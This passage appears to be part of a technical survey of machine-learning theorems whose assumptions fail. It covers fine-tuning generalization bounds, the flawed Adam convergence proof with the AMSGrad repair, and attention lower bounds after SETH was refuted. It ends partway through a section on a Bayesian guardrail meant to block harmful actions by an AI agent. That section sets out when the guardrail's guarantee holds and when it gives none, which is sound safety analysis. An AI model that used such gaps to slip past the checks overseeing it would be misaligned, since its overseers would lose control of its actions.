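A more serious problem is that the base model must not depend on the training prompts. The proof assigns every update its share of δ before anyone draws the prompts, and an update has no meaning without the base model it modifies. Zhu and colleagues call the base model "fixed" and require the same decoder for every update, but they do not state that the base model must be independent of the prompts, so this is a hidden assumption. They also do not discuss whether pretraining, the base model's original training, included the prompts. They removed mathematics from one general-knowledge source, but they did so to keep their own domains separate.

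The bound can fail if the base model has already memorised the answers. Suppose it memorised all 456,285 maths problems and their answers during pretraining. An update of a few bits might then be enough to make it recite the answers. Measured accuracy would be 100%, C(h) would be tiny, and the formula would guarantee more than 97% on new problems, however badly the model did on them. Nothing suggests that Qwen3.5-4B memorised that much. If it had recited the answers in the required format, its score before fine-tuning would have been high and fine-tuning could not have added much. But the prompts come largely from public collections that are older than the model, and partial memorisation would be hard to rule out from the scores alone.

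Lamb and colleagues explicitly state the condition that the base model must be independent of the particular examples in the sample, although it may have learned from other examples of the same kind. They add that they are not aware of their test collections being in the base models' training data, which is weaker than knowing they are absent.

Another solution is to include the whole model in the bound's complexity penalty, so that no part of it has to be independent of the data. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, did this for LLaMA2 models whose pretraining data they did not know. They evaluated publicly available versions of the models, already compressed to about two bits per weight, on a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. The bound for the 70-billion-weight model was 6.39 bits per token, against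 14.97 for random guessing. To use tokens as data points even though neighbouring tokens depend on each other, they bounded only the average loss when the next token is redrawn after each context in the sample, so the theorem does not cover new contexts.

In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) shortened the description of a whole model further. A student model generates candidate training samples from its own distribution, a teacher model picks among them, and the code records only the picks. Each pick takes few bits when the two models nearly agree, so the total depends on how much the student learns from the teacher, not on its number of weights. For models with billions of weights, the resulting bounds were tighter than bounds based on 4-bit quantization, even assuming that quantization caused no errors.

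Neither approach would fix the fine-tuning guarantee. Counting two bits for each of the base model's four billion weights would give a penalty of about 7,800 percentage points with only 456,285 prompts. A developer who doubts that the base model is independent of the prompts needs new prompts.

### Comparison with an ordinary test

The test-set bound can be used if new prompts are available. If a finished model answers 4,096 fresh prompts once each, its true accuracy is at most 1.9 points below its test accuracy, with 95% confidence. The corresponding penalty in the 2026 guarantee is 10.9 points for the maths student. The test-set bound also works for the teacher, because it doesn't depend on the size of the update. Testing both models on the same prompts would raise the 1.9-point penalty only to 2.1 points.

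Zhu and colleagues themselves prove a version of this result, in which the compression term disappears if labelled prompts from another distribution are available and the choice of student did not depend on them. They use this version to test each student on the other three domains.

Saving data, the usual reason to prefer a bound from the training set, matters little here. Each training run lasted 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so one teacher run and one student run together used at most 25,600 of the 456,285 maths prompts. Setting aside 4,096 would have taken less than 1% of the collection. The prompts for measuring accuracy were drawn at random from the whole collection, so about 94% of them probably played no part in those two runs. The model therefore barely depended on the prompts used to measure its accuracy, and that dependence is mostly what the compression term corrects for.

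The argument for a training-set bound is stronger when labels are scarce. Lamb and colleagues obtained informative bounds from as few as 792 labelled examples, using all of them for both training and certification. A training-set bound also holds for every update at once, so a developer can compare many candidates on the same data, as long as the description of the chosen one includes any settings needed to reconstruct it.

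The size of the update also helps explain why the student works. An update of 7,726 bits is too small to store the answers to hundreds of thousands of maths problems, so a student that solves many of them must have learned something more general or become better at using what the base model knew. But this explains only the effect of the update. Most of the student's ability comes from the base model's four billion weights, which the theorem takes as given.

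### How much a bound has to beat

A bound can count as non-vacuous while guaranteeing much less than an improvement over the base model. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) gives an upper bound of 14.84 bits per token on the loss of GPT-2. This counts as non-vacuous because random guessing has a loss of 15.62 bits, but the measured loss is only 7.37. A loss of 14.84 bits is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 29,000 tokens, while the measured loss is equivalent to choosing among about 165.

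The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal state as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary of features. The bound adds a penalty for choosing which features to keep. On 70,000 short passages, this penalty was about 6.96 bits, nearly all of the gap between the bound and the measured loss.

Most of that penalty comes from an approximation. The method keeps 24,399 of the 24,576 features, which amounts to choosing 177 to leave out. The approximate formula greatly overestimates the number of ways to do this. Another form of the theorem uses the exact count, which reduces the penalty to about 1.4 bits and the bound to about 9.3.

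Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the unmodified model would give an even tighter bound. With their reported numbers, that bound is below 7.7 bits. They defend their longer argument as an explanation, because it links performance on new text to the sparsity of the model's internal features. But the selection keeps more than 99% of the dictionary, so it provides little evidence for that explanation.

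A better baseline for language is a simple model, such as a table of token statistics. Lotfi and colleagues computed token-level bounds for such tables on a large collection of web text. The bound was 11.3 bits for a table of overall token frequencies, which ignores context, and 10.5 bits for a table that also uses the previous token. GPT-2's bound on the same text was 7.6 bits, a stronger guarantee than either table's. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used a different collection, but a bound of 14.84 bits would not distinguish GPT-2 from a frequency table.

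Bounds for prompts need the same scrutiny. Madras and colleagues searched for a prompt that makes a language model detect hate speech, and penalised each prompt more heavily the less probable a language model found it. The short prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a test error of 11.2%. Its error bound was 46.8% when the researchers computed its probability as the continuation of a short description of the task. A longer prompt, optimised for accuracy alone, made fewer training errors, but its bound was 163%. The researchers call a bound below 50% a promising step, but say it may not be low enough to be useful. If less than 46.8% of the comments are hate speech, a classifier that always answers "no" has a lower error rate than the bound guarantees.

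## The convergence proof of the Adam optimizer

Some theorems are about the training method rather than the trained model, and guarantee that training will settle on good weights. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) introduced what is now the most widely used training method for neural networks, and gave a proof that it does almost as well as the best fixed choice of weights. Unlike a vacuous bound, which is true, this theorem is false as stated, because its proof relies on a hidden assumption.

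### Adam's update rule and the regret bound

The gradient g_t is the slope of the loss at step t. Ordinary gradient descent moves each weight against its gradient, by an amount proportional to the gradient's size. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m_t = β₁ m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂) g_t²

It then changes the weight x as follows, where α_t is the step size:

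x_(t+1) = x_t − α_t m_t / √v_t

The numbers β₁ and β₂ lie between 0 and 1 and control how slowly old gradients fade from Adam's two averages. Kingma and Ba suggest 0.9 and 0.999. Dividing by √v_t keeps a weight with large gradients from taking much larger steps than one with small gradients. The full algorithm also corrects both averages for starting at zero and adds a tiny constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

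The theorem belongs to online convex optimization, which treats training as a game. In each round the algorithm picks a point x_t, then learns the loss function f_t for that round and pays f_t(x_t). The functions can change from round to round, but each must be convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The algorithm's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single point in hindsight:

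R(T) = Σ f_t(x_t) − min over x of Σ f_t(x)

Kingma and Ba assume that the gradients are bounded, that all the points Adam visits lie within a distance D of each other, and that β₁² is less than √β₂. They also assume that the step size shrinks as α/√t and that β₁ decays towards zero. Under these assumptions, the theorem bounds the regret by a constant times √T, so the average regret per round goes to zero.

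Kingma and Ba acknowledge that their analysis does not apply to non-convex problems, which include training neural networks. Even if the proof had been correct, the theorem's assumption of convexity would not have held in Adam's main use.

### The step that fails

For a single weight, the proof arrives at a sum with one term per round:

Σ (x_t − x*)² ( √v_t/α_t − √v_(t−1)/α_(t−1) )

where x* is the best fixed point. The proof replaces every squared distance (x_t − x*)² with D², citing the assumption that distances are at most D. The differences in the second bracket then cancel in succession, and little more than D²√v_T/α_T remains.

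This replacement is valid only if no difference is negative. Suppose D² is 4, two successive differences are +3 and −3, and the corresponding squared distances are 4 and 1. The real sum is 3·4 − 3·1 = 9, but the replacement gives 3·4 − 3·4 = 0, which is not an upper bound on 9.

The proof therefore requires that √v_t/α_t never decrease. Gradient descent meets this condition because it has no v_t and its step size only shrinks. AdaGrad, an older method, meets it by averaging all past squared gradients with equal weight. Adam gives older gradients less and less weight, so v_t can fall quickly after a large one. With β₂ = 0.999, a gradient of zero reduces v_t by 0.1%, and after the first 1,000 steps the step size shrinks too slowly to offset this.

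Reddi, Kale and Kumar pointed out this hidden assumption in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019, first presented in 2018). They also found faults in two supporting lemmas. One fails in its first case when gradients are small. If the gradient and its upper bound are both 0.1, the lemma implies that 0.1 is at most 0.02.

### A counterexample with three slopes

A theorem can be true even if its proof has a gap, so Reddi and colleagues also constructed a problem on which Adam fails. In this problem, x must stay between −1 and +1. The loss is Cx on steps 1, 4, 7 and so on, and −x on all other steps, with C greater than 2. Over any three consecutive steps the losses sum to (C − 2)x, so the best constant choice of x is −1 and the worst is +1.

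They set β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 for C = 3. The table shows the first six steps from the best point, −1, with α = 0.5 and without Adam's bias correction.

| Step | Slope | √v_t | Move | New position | √v_t/α_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.85 | −0.53 (blocked) | −1.00 | 5.7 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.31 | +0.27 | −0.73 | 3.7 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.03 | +0.28 | −0.45 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.86 | −0.26 | −0.71 | 11.5 |
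| 5 | −1 | 1.31 | +0.17 | −0.54 | 5.9 |
| 6 | −1 | 1.04 | +0.20 | −0.34 | 5.1 |

On step 4, Adam divides the slope of 3 by 2.86, which gives about 1.05. It divides the next two slopes of −1 by 1.31 and 1.04, which gives −0.76 and −0.97. Together these two outweigh the 1.05, so x drifts to the right. It reaches +1 after 81 steps and returns there every third step after that. Gradient descent would move x to the left, because 3 is more than 1 + 1. The last column shows the hidden assumption failing, for example between steps 4 and 5.

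Reddi and colleagues start at +1 and prove that the regret is at least 2C − 4 for every three steps. For C = 3, the regret is therefore at least 600 after 900 steps. With the same settings, Kingma and Ba's formula gives an upper bound of only about 230.

The example adds one step to Adam, which moves any point that leaves the interval back to the nearest end. This keeps the distances bounded, as the theorem requires. The added step can't be what breaks the guarantee, because it never takes x further from the best point, and the rest of Kingma and Ba's argument would still work.

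A β₂ of 0.1 is far from the recommended 0.999, but Reddi and colleagues prove that Adam fails on a similar problem for every fixed pair with β₁ less than √β₂. In these problems, the large slope comes once every C steps, for a large enough C. In a simulation with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, the slope was 1,010 on one step in 101 and −10 on the rest, and Adam again went to +1. Drawing the slopes at random instead of in a fixed cycle did not prevent this.

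### The AMSGrad repair

Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant called AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v_t so far instead of the current one. That maximum can't fall, so the condition always holds. In the example, AMSGrad divides all three slopes by about 2.86 from step 4 on. The slope of 3 still counts for 1.05, but the slopes of −1 now count for 0.35 each, so x moves towards −1.

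Reddi and colleagues proved a regret bound for AMSGrad that grows like √T, but their proof had a gap too. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that both this proof and the original Adam proof treated settings that change from step to step as if they were equal. They gave a counterexample to the faulty step, a new proof for AMSGrad and a modified algorithm, AdamX. The 2019 version of Reddi and colleagues' paper spells out the changing values of β₁ and restores a constant factor missing from the original bound.

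### When unmodified Adam converges

Each counterexample is a problem constructed to make Adam fail for values of β₁ and β₂ chosen beforehand. People who train models, by contrast, start with a problem and adjust the settings until training works. In the three-slope example with C = 3 and β₁ = 0, the drift changes direction once β₂ exceeds about 0.47. Adam with the recommended β₂ of 0.999 therefore moves toward the minimum at −1, and a counterexample for that setting needs a different problem.

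*Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) turned this observation into a theorem. An extended version, *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), simplifies the proof and covers another way of sampling the data. The theorem applies to a data set split into n batches. It assumes neither convexity nor bounded gradients, but it requires each batch's gradient to change at a limited rate and limits how large the batch gradients can be where the overall gradient is small. If β₁ is less than √β₂ and β₂ is above a threshold that depends on the problem, Adam reaches points where the overall gradient is close to zero. The overall gradient gets arbitrarily close to zero if every batch's gradient is zero wherever the overall gradient is.

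This conclusion is weaker than a regret bound, since a gradient can also be zero at a poor solution, but it applies to non-convex problems. It is also compatible with the counterexamples, which show that any fixed settings fail on some problem, because the theorem only guarantees that each problem it covers has settings that work. Zhang and colleagues also prove that Adam can diverge to infinity when β₂ is too small for a given n, so some lower limit on β₂ is necessary.

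The threshold is very demanding, however. When the data are reshuffled on each pass, as is usual in practice, the theorem requires

β₂ ≥ 1 − c (1 − β₁ⁿ) / n^5.5

with a constant c of at most 1. Kingma and Ba's defaults, 0.9 and 0.999, can satisfy this only if the whole data set fits into one or two batches. For 0.9 and 0.95, common settings for large language models, it has to fit into one. For ordinary training runs, then, the theorem has an unrealised assumption. Zhang and colleagues state that their threshold is sufficient for convergence and that they do not claim it is tight.

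The theorem still supports a useful qualitative rule, which is to raise β₂ when batches are small. Zhang and colleagues tried 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂ on each of two image collections. Large values of β₂ worked well with almost any β₁, while small values of both gave errors about 1.4 times as large. Zhang and colleagues also cite another group's tuning results for a language model with 1.2 billion weights, where the best β₂ was 0.999 for batches of 64 and 0.95 for batches of 2,048 or more.

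Zhang and colleagues note that some other recent proofs assume bounded gradients, which rules out one kind of divergence in advance, and that others require β₁ and β₂ to depend on the planned number of steps. Several give bounds proportional to 1/ε. At the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, that factor is 100 million, so such a bound could easily be vacuous. *ADOPT* (2024) instead changes the algorithm by excluding the current gradient from the average that scales it, which allows convergence for any β₂.

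Heilman and Mohanty (2026) strengthen the negative results in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*. They prove that for every fixed β₁ and β₂ below 1, Adam fails on a repeating sequence of slopes 2 + δ, −1 and −1, for some small δ that depends on the settings. The earlier proof by Reddi and colleagues required β₁ to be less than √β₂ and used slopes that could be arbitrarily large. The new result also covers several related optimizers, including AdamW and Muon, which people use to train language models.

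However, the worst point in the interval, where Adam ends up in this example, can be only slightly worse than the best. The average regret tends to 2δ/3. For β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, by Heilman and Mohanty's formulas, δ can be at most about 0.003, so the average regret stays below 0.002 per step.

### What the false theorem cost

There is little sign that the false theorem harmed the models people trained. Heilman and Mohanty list the published settings for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, which used Adam or AdamW with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. These settings are in the range where Reddi and colleagues proved that Adam can fail, yet training worked for all three models. Adam also remains more widely used than AMSGrad, which has a better guarantee. One reason is probably that the case for Adam never depended on the theorem. Kingma and Ba tested the method on several kinds of neural network, and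 anyone could repeat such tests on their own problem.

The harm to theory is easier to document. *Neural Taylor Approximations* (2016) restated the regret bound as a theorem that Kingma and Ba had proved. *Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, still gives Adam a regret of order √T, even though that claim has been refuted. A reader who relied on either source would believe that Adam is safe on every convex problem with bounded gradients, whatever the value of β₂. The search for the error in the proof also led to the useful advice about β₂ and batch size.

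The error in the proof could have done more harm if nobody had been able to test the conclusion. Developers can watch the loss during training and change the settings if it doesn't fall. They would get no such warning if a guarantee about rare events were false.

### A boundedness assumption lost in retelling

Kingma and Ba stated that the distances between Adam's points must be bounded, but a similar condition was missing from a theorem about actor-critic learning. In this form of reinforcement learning, one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how good they are. Neuroscientists use such algorithms to model how the brain works out which past actions led to a reward, and they cite convergence theorems from the mathematical literature.

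In 2026, Yang, in *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos*, showed that one widely cited theorem is false in the form in which people commonly retell it. Without a boundedness assumption, the learning process can diverge. Kairos is a system of several AI agents that checks scientific claims using formal proofs, randomized tests and a simulation of neurons. Its Lean code for this case contains 17 theorems:

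- 12 have complete proofs.
- 2 are conditional on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Yang documents these axioms and reports that a companion library proves them.
- 3 are deliberate counterexamples, which establish the refutation.

The fault Yang identifies is in the retelling, so the original theorem may well be correct. Restoring the assumption makes the statement true, but anyone who applies it to the brain then has to argue that the quantities in the model stay bounded.

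A proof can sometimes derive boundedness from conditions that are easier to control. For one family of actor-critic methods, *Mirror descent actor-critic methods for entropy regularised MDPs in general spaces* (2026) proves that the critic's parameters stay bounded if the critic's step size is small enough and the actor's policy stays within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of a reference distribution. The user can set the step size directly, but the limit on the policy needs separate justification.

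## Lower bounds for attention after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted

Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, use attention to let each word in a text draw on the others. Some theorems appeared to rule out any much faster way of computing attention. Unlike the original Adam proof, they state the assumption they rely on, but that assumption turned out to be false in October 2026.

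### The quadratic cost of attention

A language model splits its text into n tokens. In attention, each token i has a query q_i and a key k_i, which are vectors of d numbers, and a value v_i. The output for token i is

Σ_j e^(q_i·k_j) v_j / Σ_j e^(q_i·k_j)

For each query, attention computes a weighted average of the values, with the most weight on the keys that best match the query. Direct evaluation takes an inner product for every pair of tokens, so 1,000 tokens need a million inner products and 100,000 tokens need 10 billion. Huang and Chen (2026) point out in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* that, for a fixed dimension d, the input and output grow only in proportion to the number of tokens n. A much faster method is therefore conceivable.

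An algorithm is truly subquadratic if its running time grows no faster than n^(2−ε) for some fixed ε > 0. Three papers gave evidence that no such algorithm exists:

- Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, proved that no truly subquadratic algorithm computes attention, even approximately, when d grows faster than log n. They assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH).
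- Alman and Song (2023), in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, found a threshold for d proportional to log n, with scores divided by d. If the entries of the queries and keys grow more slowly than √(log n), an almost linear algorithm approximates attention very accurately. If they can reach a constant multiple of √(log n), no truly subquadratic algorithm can do so, assuming SETH.
- Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, considered replacements for attention. Assuming a standard hardness conjecture, they proved that no truly subquadratic model of any design can perform certain document-comparison tasks that a transformer can perform.

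### SETH and orthogonal vectors

SETH concerns a logic puzzle called k-SAT. The input is a list of m clauses over n true-or-false variables. Each clause joins at most k variables or negated variables with "or". The task is to decide whether some assignment of the variables makes every clause true. Trying all 2^n assignments always works. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, gives two hypotheses about how far anyone can improve on this:

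- The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH): there is a c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT requires time 2^(cn).
- SETH: for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n).

ETH allows large improvements on exhaustive search, as long as the time stays exponential. SETH implies ETH and adds that the improvement must vanish as k grows. Ryan Williams's slides *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* list a running time of about 2^(n − n/k), which is 2^(0.67n) for k = 3 but 2^(0.99n) for k = 100.

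A reduction turns one problem into another, so that a fast algorithm for the second also solves the first. The standard reduction from SAT works as follows:

1. Split the variables into two halves. Each half has N = 2^(n/2) partial assignments.
2. Turn each partial assignment into a vector with one entry per clause. The entry is 0 if the partial assignment already makes the clause true, and 1 otherwise.
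3. Search for an orthogonal pair, one vector from each list whose inner product is 0.

An inner product of 0 means no clause has a 1 in both vectors, so each clause is true under at least one half. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when an orthogonal pair exists.

*Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) gives an example with the clauses (x₁ or y₁), (not x₁ or y₂) and (x₂ or not y₁). Setting x₁ false and x₂ true leaves only the first clause unsatisfied, which gives the vector (1, 0, 0). Setting y₁ true and y₂ false gives (0, 1, 1). The inner product is 0, so the two half-assignments together satisfy the formula. If y₁ and y₂ are both false, the second vector is (1, 1, 0) and the inner product is 1, because neither half satisfies the first clause.

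Comparing all pairs takes about N² = 2^n steps, roughly as many as trying every assignment. But an algorithm that found an orthogonal pair in N^(2−ε) steps would solve SAT in about 2^((1−ε/2)n). With 40 variables, each list has about a million vectors, and an N^1.9 algorithm would need 2^38 steps instead of 2^40.

For fixed k, the sparsification lemma lets the reduction assume that the number of clauses is proportional to n, with a small increase in running time. The vectors then have dimension proportional to log N, so SETH implies the orthogonal vectors conjecture. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) states the conjecture for pairs as the claim that for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm running in time N^(2−ε) can find an orthogonal pair with one vector from each of two lists of N vectors of dimension c log N.

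### From orthogonal vectors to attention

A fast attention algorithm would give a fast way to find orthogonal pairs. Given two lists of binary vectors, a_1 to a_N and b_1 to b_N, let β = 2 ln(4N). The queries are the vectors −βa_i, and the keys are the vectors b_j, each with value 1. An extra key has value 0, and an extra coordinate gives this key a score of −β/2 with every query.

An original key orthogonal to the query has weight e⁰ = 1. Every other original key has weight at most e^(−β) = 1/(16N²), and the added key has weight 1/(4N). If at least one original key is orthogonal to the query, the output is at least 1/(1 + 1/(4N)), and so at least 0.8. If none is, the original keys have a total weight of at most 1/(16N), a quarter of the added key's weight, so the output is at most 0.2. Any attention algorithm with an error below 0.3 can therefore distinguish the two cases.

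The vectors have only one more coordinate than before, so a truly subquadratic attention algorithm that worked for every d proportional to log n would refute the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which would be impossible if SETH were true. This simple construction needs entries larger than Alman and Song's threshold, and reaching that threshold takes a more delicate argument.

### The refutation

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that ETH is false in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Fortnow's post gives the result. For every fixed k, the algorithm counts the solutions of a k-SAT formula in time

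(n + m)^O(1) · 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

The second exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which contradicts ETH. Because the algorithm works for every fixed k, it also contradicts SETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed on October 27 with an independent refutation. An internal Claude model had found the paper's core algorithm on October 16 without human input.

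Both algorithms are algebraic. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) describes Anthropic's algorithm as rewriting the count as a sum of terms with plus and minus signs, choosing an efficient order of evaluation for each term, and repeating the process. The order can greatly change the amount of computation. For example, computing (Σ a_i b_i)(Σ c_j d_j) as written takes 2n + 1 multiplications, but multiplying out the brackets first produces n² terms.

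Both companies formalized their proofs in Lean. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that OpenAI's formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. Simpler proofs followed, including an 18-page elementary one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The refutation has no direct practical use. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The hypotheses are still false, because they are claims about how running time grows as n increases without limit. The refutation doesn't affect results that assume only that NP-complete problems have no efficient algorithm, such as a disputed proof that human-like AI is intractable.

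### What the conditional theorems now exclude

The theorem "if SETH holds, no truly subquadratic algorithm computes attention" is still correct, but only vacuously, because SETH is false. It therefore doesn't rule out a truly subquadratic algorithm. The theorem is equivalent to the claim that such an algorithm would refute SETH. Before October 2026, this was a good reason to doubt that one exists, but it no longer is, because SETH is now known to be false.

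Fortnow notes that the consequences of ETH and SETH may still be true even though the hypotheses are false, so the lower bounds for attention may still hold.

An i.i.d. assumption can fail for one data set and hold for another, but SETH is a single mathematical statement, so no choice of model or data can make it true. The proofs are still correct, and the theorems include SETH as an explicit assumption. The only error was to shorten them to "attention requires quadratic time", which nobody had proved without an assumption.

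### Bounds that need only the orthogonal vectors conjecture

The reductions also remain valid, because the step from orthogonal vectors to attention doesn't use SETH. Anyone who accepts the orthogonal vectors conjecture can therefore keep the lower bound. Huang and Chen state the result of Duman Keles and colleagues under this conjecture. Their own work, combined with a theorem by Saha, Xu and Ye, extends the quadratic bound to essentially any d that grows with n, however slowly.

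The same is true of document comparison. If we represent each document by a binary vector that records which words it contains, two documents with no words in common are orthogonal. A fast way to find the least similar pair across two collections would therefore directly contradict the orthogonal vectors conjecture.

The new SAT algorithms do not refute the orthogonal vectors conjecture, because the reduction goes only from SAT to orthogonal vectors. The reduction generates both lists of vectors from a short formula, which a SAT algorithm can exploit, but arbitrary lists of N vectors need not have a short description. Chukhin confirms that the conjecture is still open. For dimension c log N, the best known algorithm takes time N^(2 − 1/O(log c)), so the exponent approaches 2 as c grows.

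However, the evidence for the conjecture is weaker than it was. SETH had supported it, and so had the hyperclique hypothesis, which implied that orthogonal vectors are hard to find in moderately high dimensions. Fischer refuted the hyperclique hypothesis with an algorithm found mostly by AI. Related conjectures were refuted in the same period. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, solved 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers that add up to zero, in time n^1.9992. Many researchers had believed the exponent could not go below 2.

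*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch's post on the Computational Complexity blog, includes notes from two years earlier on why people believed such conjectures. For 3SUM, the only reasons in the notes were the many failed attempts to find a faster algorithm and the author's own opinion. Much of the remaining case for the orthogonal vectors conjecture also rests on failed attempts and expert opinion, and AI systems have recently succeeded where many such attempts had failed.

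### Replacement assumptions

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the false hypotheses with a weaker one from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which states that no algorithm solves SAT on inputs of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with it, and many lower bounds based on ETH still hold under it with a slightly smaller exponent.

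The Satisfiability Hypothesis cannot restore the attention bounds through the standard reduction. That reduction would turn a truly subquadratic algorithm for orthogonal vectors, one that runs in time N^(2−ε) on N vectors, into a SAT algorithm that runs in time 2^((1−ε/2)n). The hypothesis does not rule out such an algorithm, or even one that runs in time 2^(n/1000).

Another hypothesis discussed by Brunner and colleagues would be a better basis for the lower bound. It rules out algorithms that run in time 2^((1−ε)n) · m^O(1) for n variables and m clauses when clauses can have any length. It is still open because the new algorithms require a fixed maximum clause length. Splitting the variables into halves works for clauses of any length, although the vectors may be longer without the sparsification lemma. The hypothesis therefore rules out attention algorithms that run in time n^(2−ε) multiplied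 by a power of d, where n is now the sequence length.

*Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* instead derives a near-quadratic lower bound for orthogonal vectors from a new assumption about a special family of formulas. Both replacement assumptions are unproven, so a lower bound based on either is only as credible as that assumption.

### Results without any hypothesis

Alman and Song's fast algorithm for small entries does not depend on SETH, and neither do some limits on alternatives to attention. For example, a model that reads a text once and keeps only s bits of memory can end in at most 2^s states, so if texts can be longer than s bits, it cannot reproduce all of them. This argument gives a lower bound on memory but not on running time.

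For running time, Chukhin proves unconditionally that circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers need at least N^(2−ε) gates to find orthogonal pairs among N vectors whose dimension is a suitable power of log N. But these circuits are so restricted that they need exponentially many gates to decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones, which an ordinary program does in one pass. The bound therefore doesn't rule out algebraic algorithms like those that refuted ETH.

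Current methods are far from proving an unconditional quadratic lower bound for attention on ordinary computers. Chukhin notes that nobody has proved even a faster-than-linear lower bound on the size of general circuits for any problem in NP, a class that includes orthogonal vectors.

### The fastest known algorithms

The new SAT algorithms remove the lower bounds for attention but don't speed it up, because the reductions turn SAT into attention and not the reverse. Progress on attention has come from other work, some of which would have been possible even if SETH had been true, because the lower bounds apply only when d grows with n.

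For fixed d, Huang and Chen give an algorithm whose running time is about n^(2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1)), where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. The exponent is 1 for d = 2 or 3, 4/3 for d = 4 or 5, and 3/2 for d = 6 or 7. At d = 128, a common size in language models, it is about 1.97. For a million tokens, that would cut the number of steps by a factor of only about 1.5, and the formula omits constant and logarithmic factors that could easily cancel the gain.

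## A Bayesian bound on the harm an AI agent can do

Unlike SETH, which is an assumption about mathematics, the assumptions behind theorems in AI safety are often about the world, so no proof can settle them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves an upper bound on the probability that an AI agent's next action causes harm. The bound holds if one of the theories the system considers is exactly right, an assumption known as realizability.

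### The most cautious plausible theory

In this setting, a theory assigns a probability to every sequence of observations and a probability of harm to every action. The system starts with a prior, which gives each theory a weight before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability the theory assigned to the observed data, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The new weights are the posterior.

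Averaging over the posterior can hide a danger. Suppose ten theories have equal weight, and the risk of an action is 1% under nine of them and 90% under the tenth. The average is 9.9%, which is far too low if the tenth theory is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose a guardrail program that rejects an action if its risk exceeds a threshold under a cautious but still plausible theory. They prove one result for i.i.d. data and another for data of any kind.

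For i.i.d. data, the cautious theory is the one with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. If the true theory has positive prior weight, then after some number N of observations, the true harm probability never exceeds the cautious theory's. This holds because the true theory eventually has more posterior weight than any other, so another theory can have a larger product only if it gives a higher harm probability.

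Before N observations, the result guarantees nothing. If the true theory has weight 0.1 and puts the risk at 90%, the product of its weight and risk is 0.09. A rival with weight 0.9 and a risk of 20% has a product of 0.18, so the guardrail uses the rival's estimate of 20%. The theorem does not say how large N is, and N depends on the unknown truth. Suppose the true theory, that a coin is fair, has prior weight 2^(−1000), and a rival with weight near 1/2 puts the chance of heads at 51%. The true theory then needs about 3.5 million tosses, on average, for its weight to match the rival's. The data that an agent collects are also rarely i.i.d., because its actions affect what it sees next.

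### Deriving the bound without i.i.d. data

Let w_t be the true theory's posterior weight after t observations, and w_0 its prior weight. Let q(z) be the probability that the true theory gives to the next observation z, and m(z) the weighted average of the probabilities that all the theories give to it. Bayes' rule changes w_t to w_t q(z)/m(z), so 1/w_t becomes (1/w_t) m(z)/q(z). Since z occurs with probability q(z), the expected new value is

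Σ q(z) · (1/w_t) · m(z)/q(z) = (1/w_t) Σ m(z) ≤ 1/w_t

where the sums cover the observations that are possible under the true theory. On average, then, 1/w_t never increases. Ville's inequality, from 1939, applies to any such quantity that cannot be negative: the probability that it ever reaches λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. For the same reason, a gambler in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying their money by 20. The starting value here is 1/w_0. Setting λ = 1/(δw_0) makes the probability at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

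w_t ≥ δw_0 at every time t

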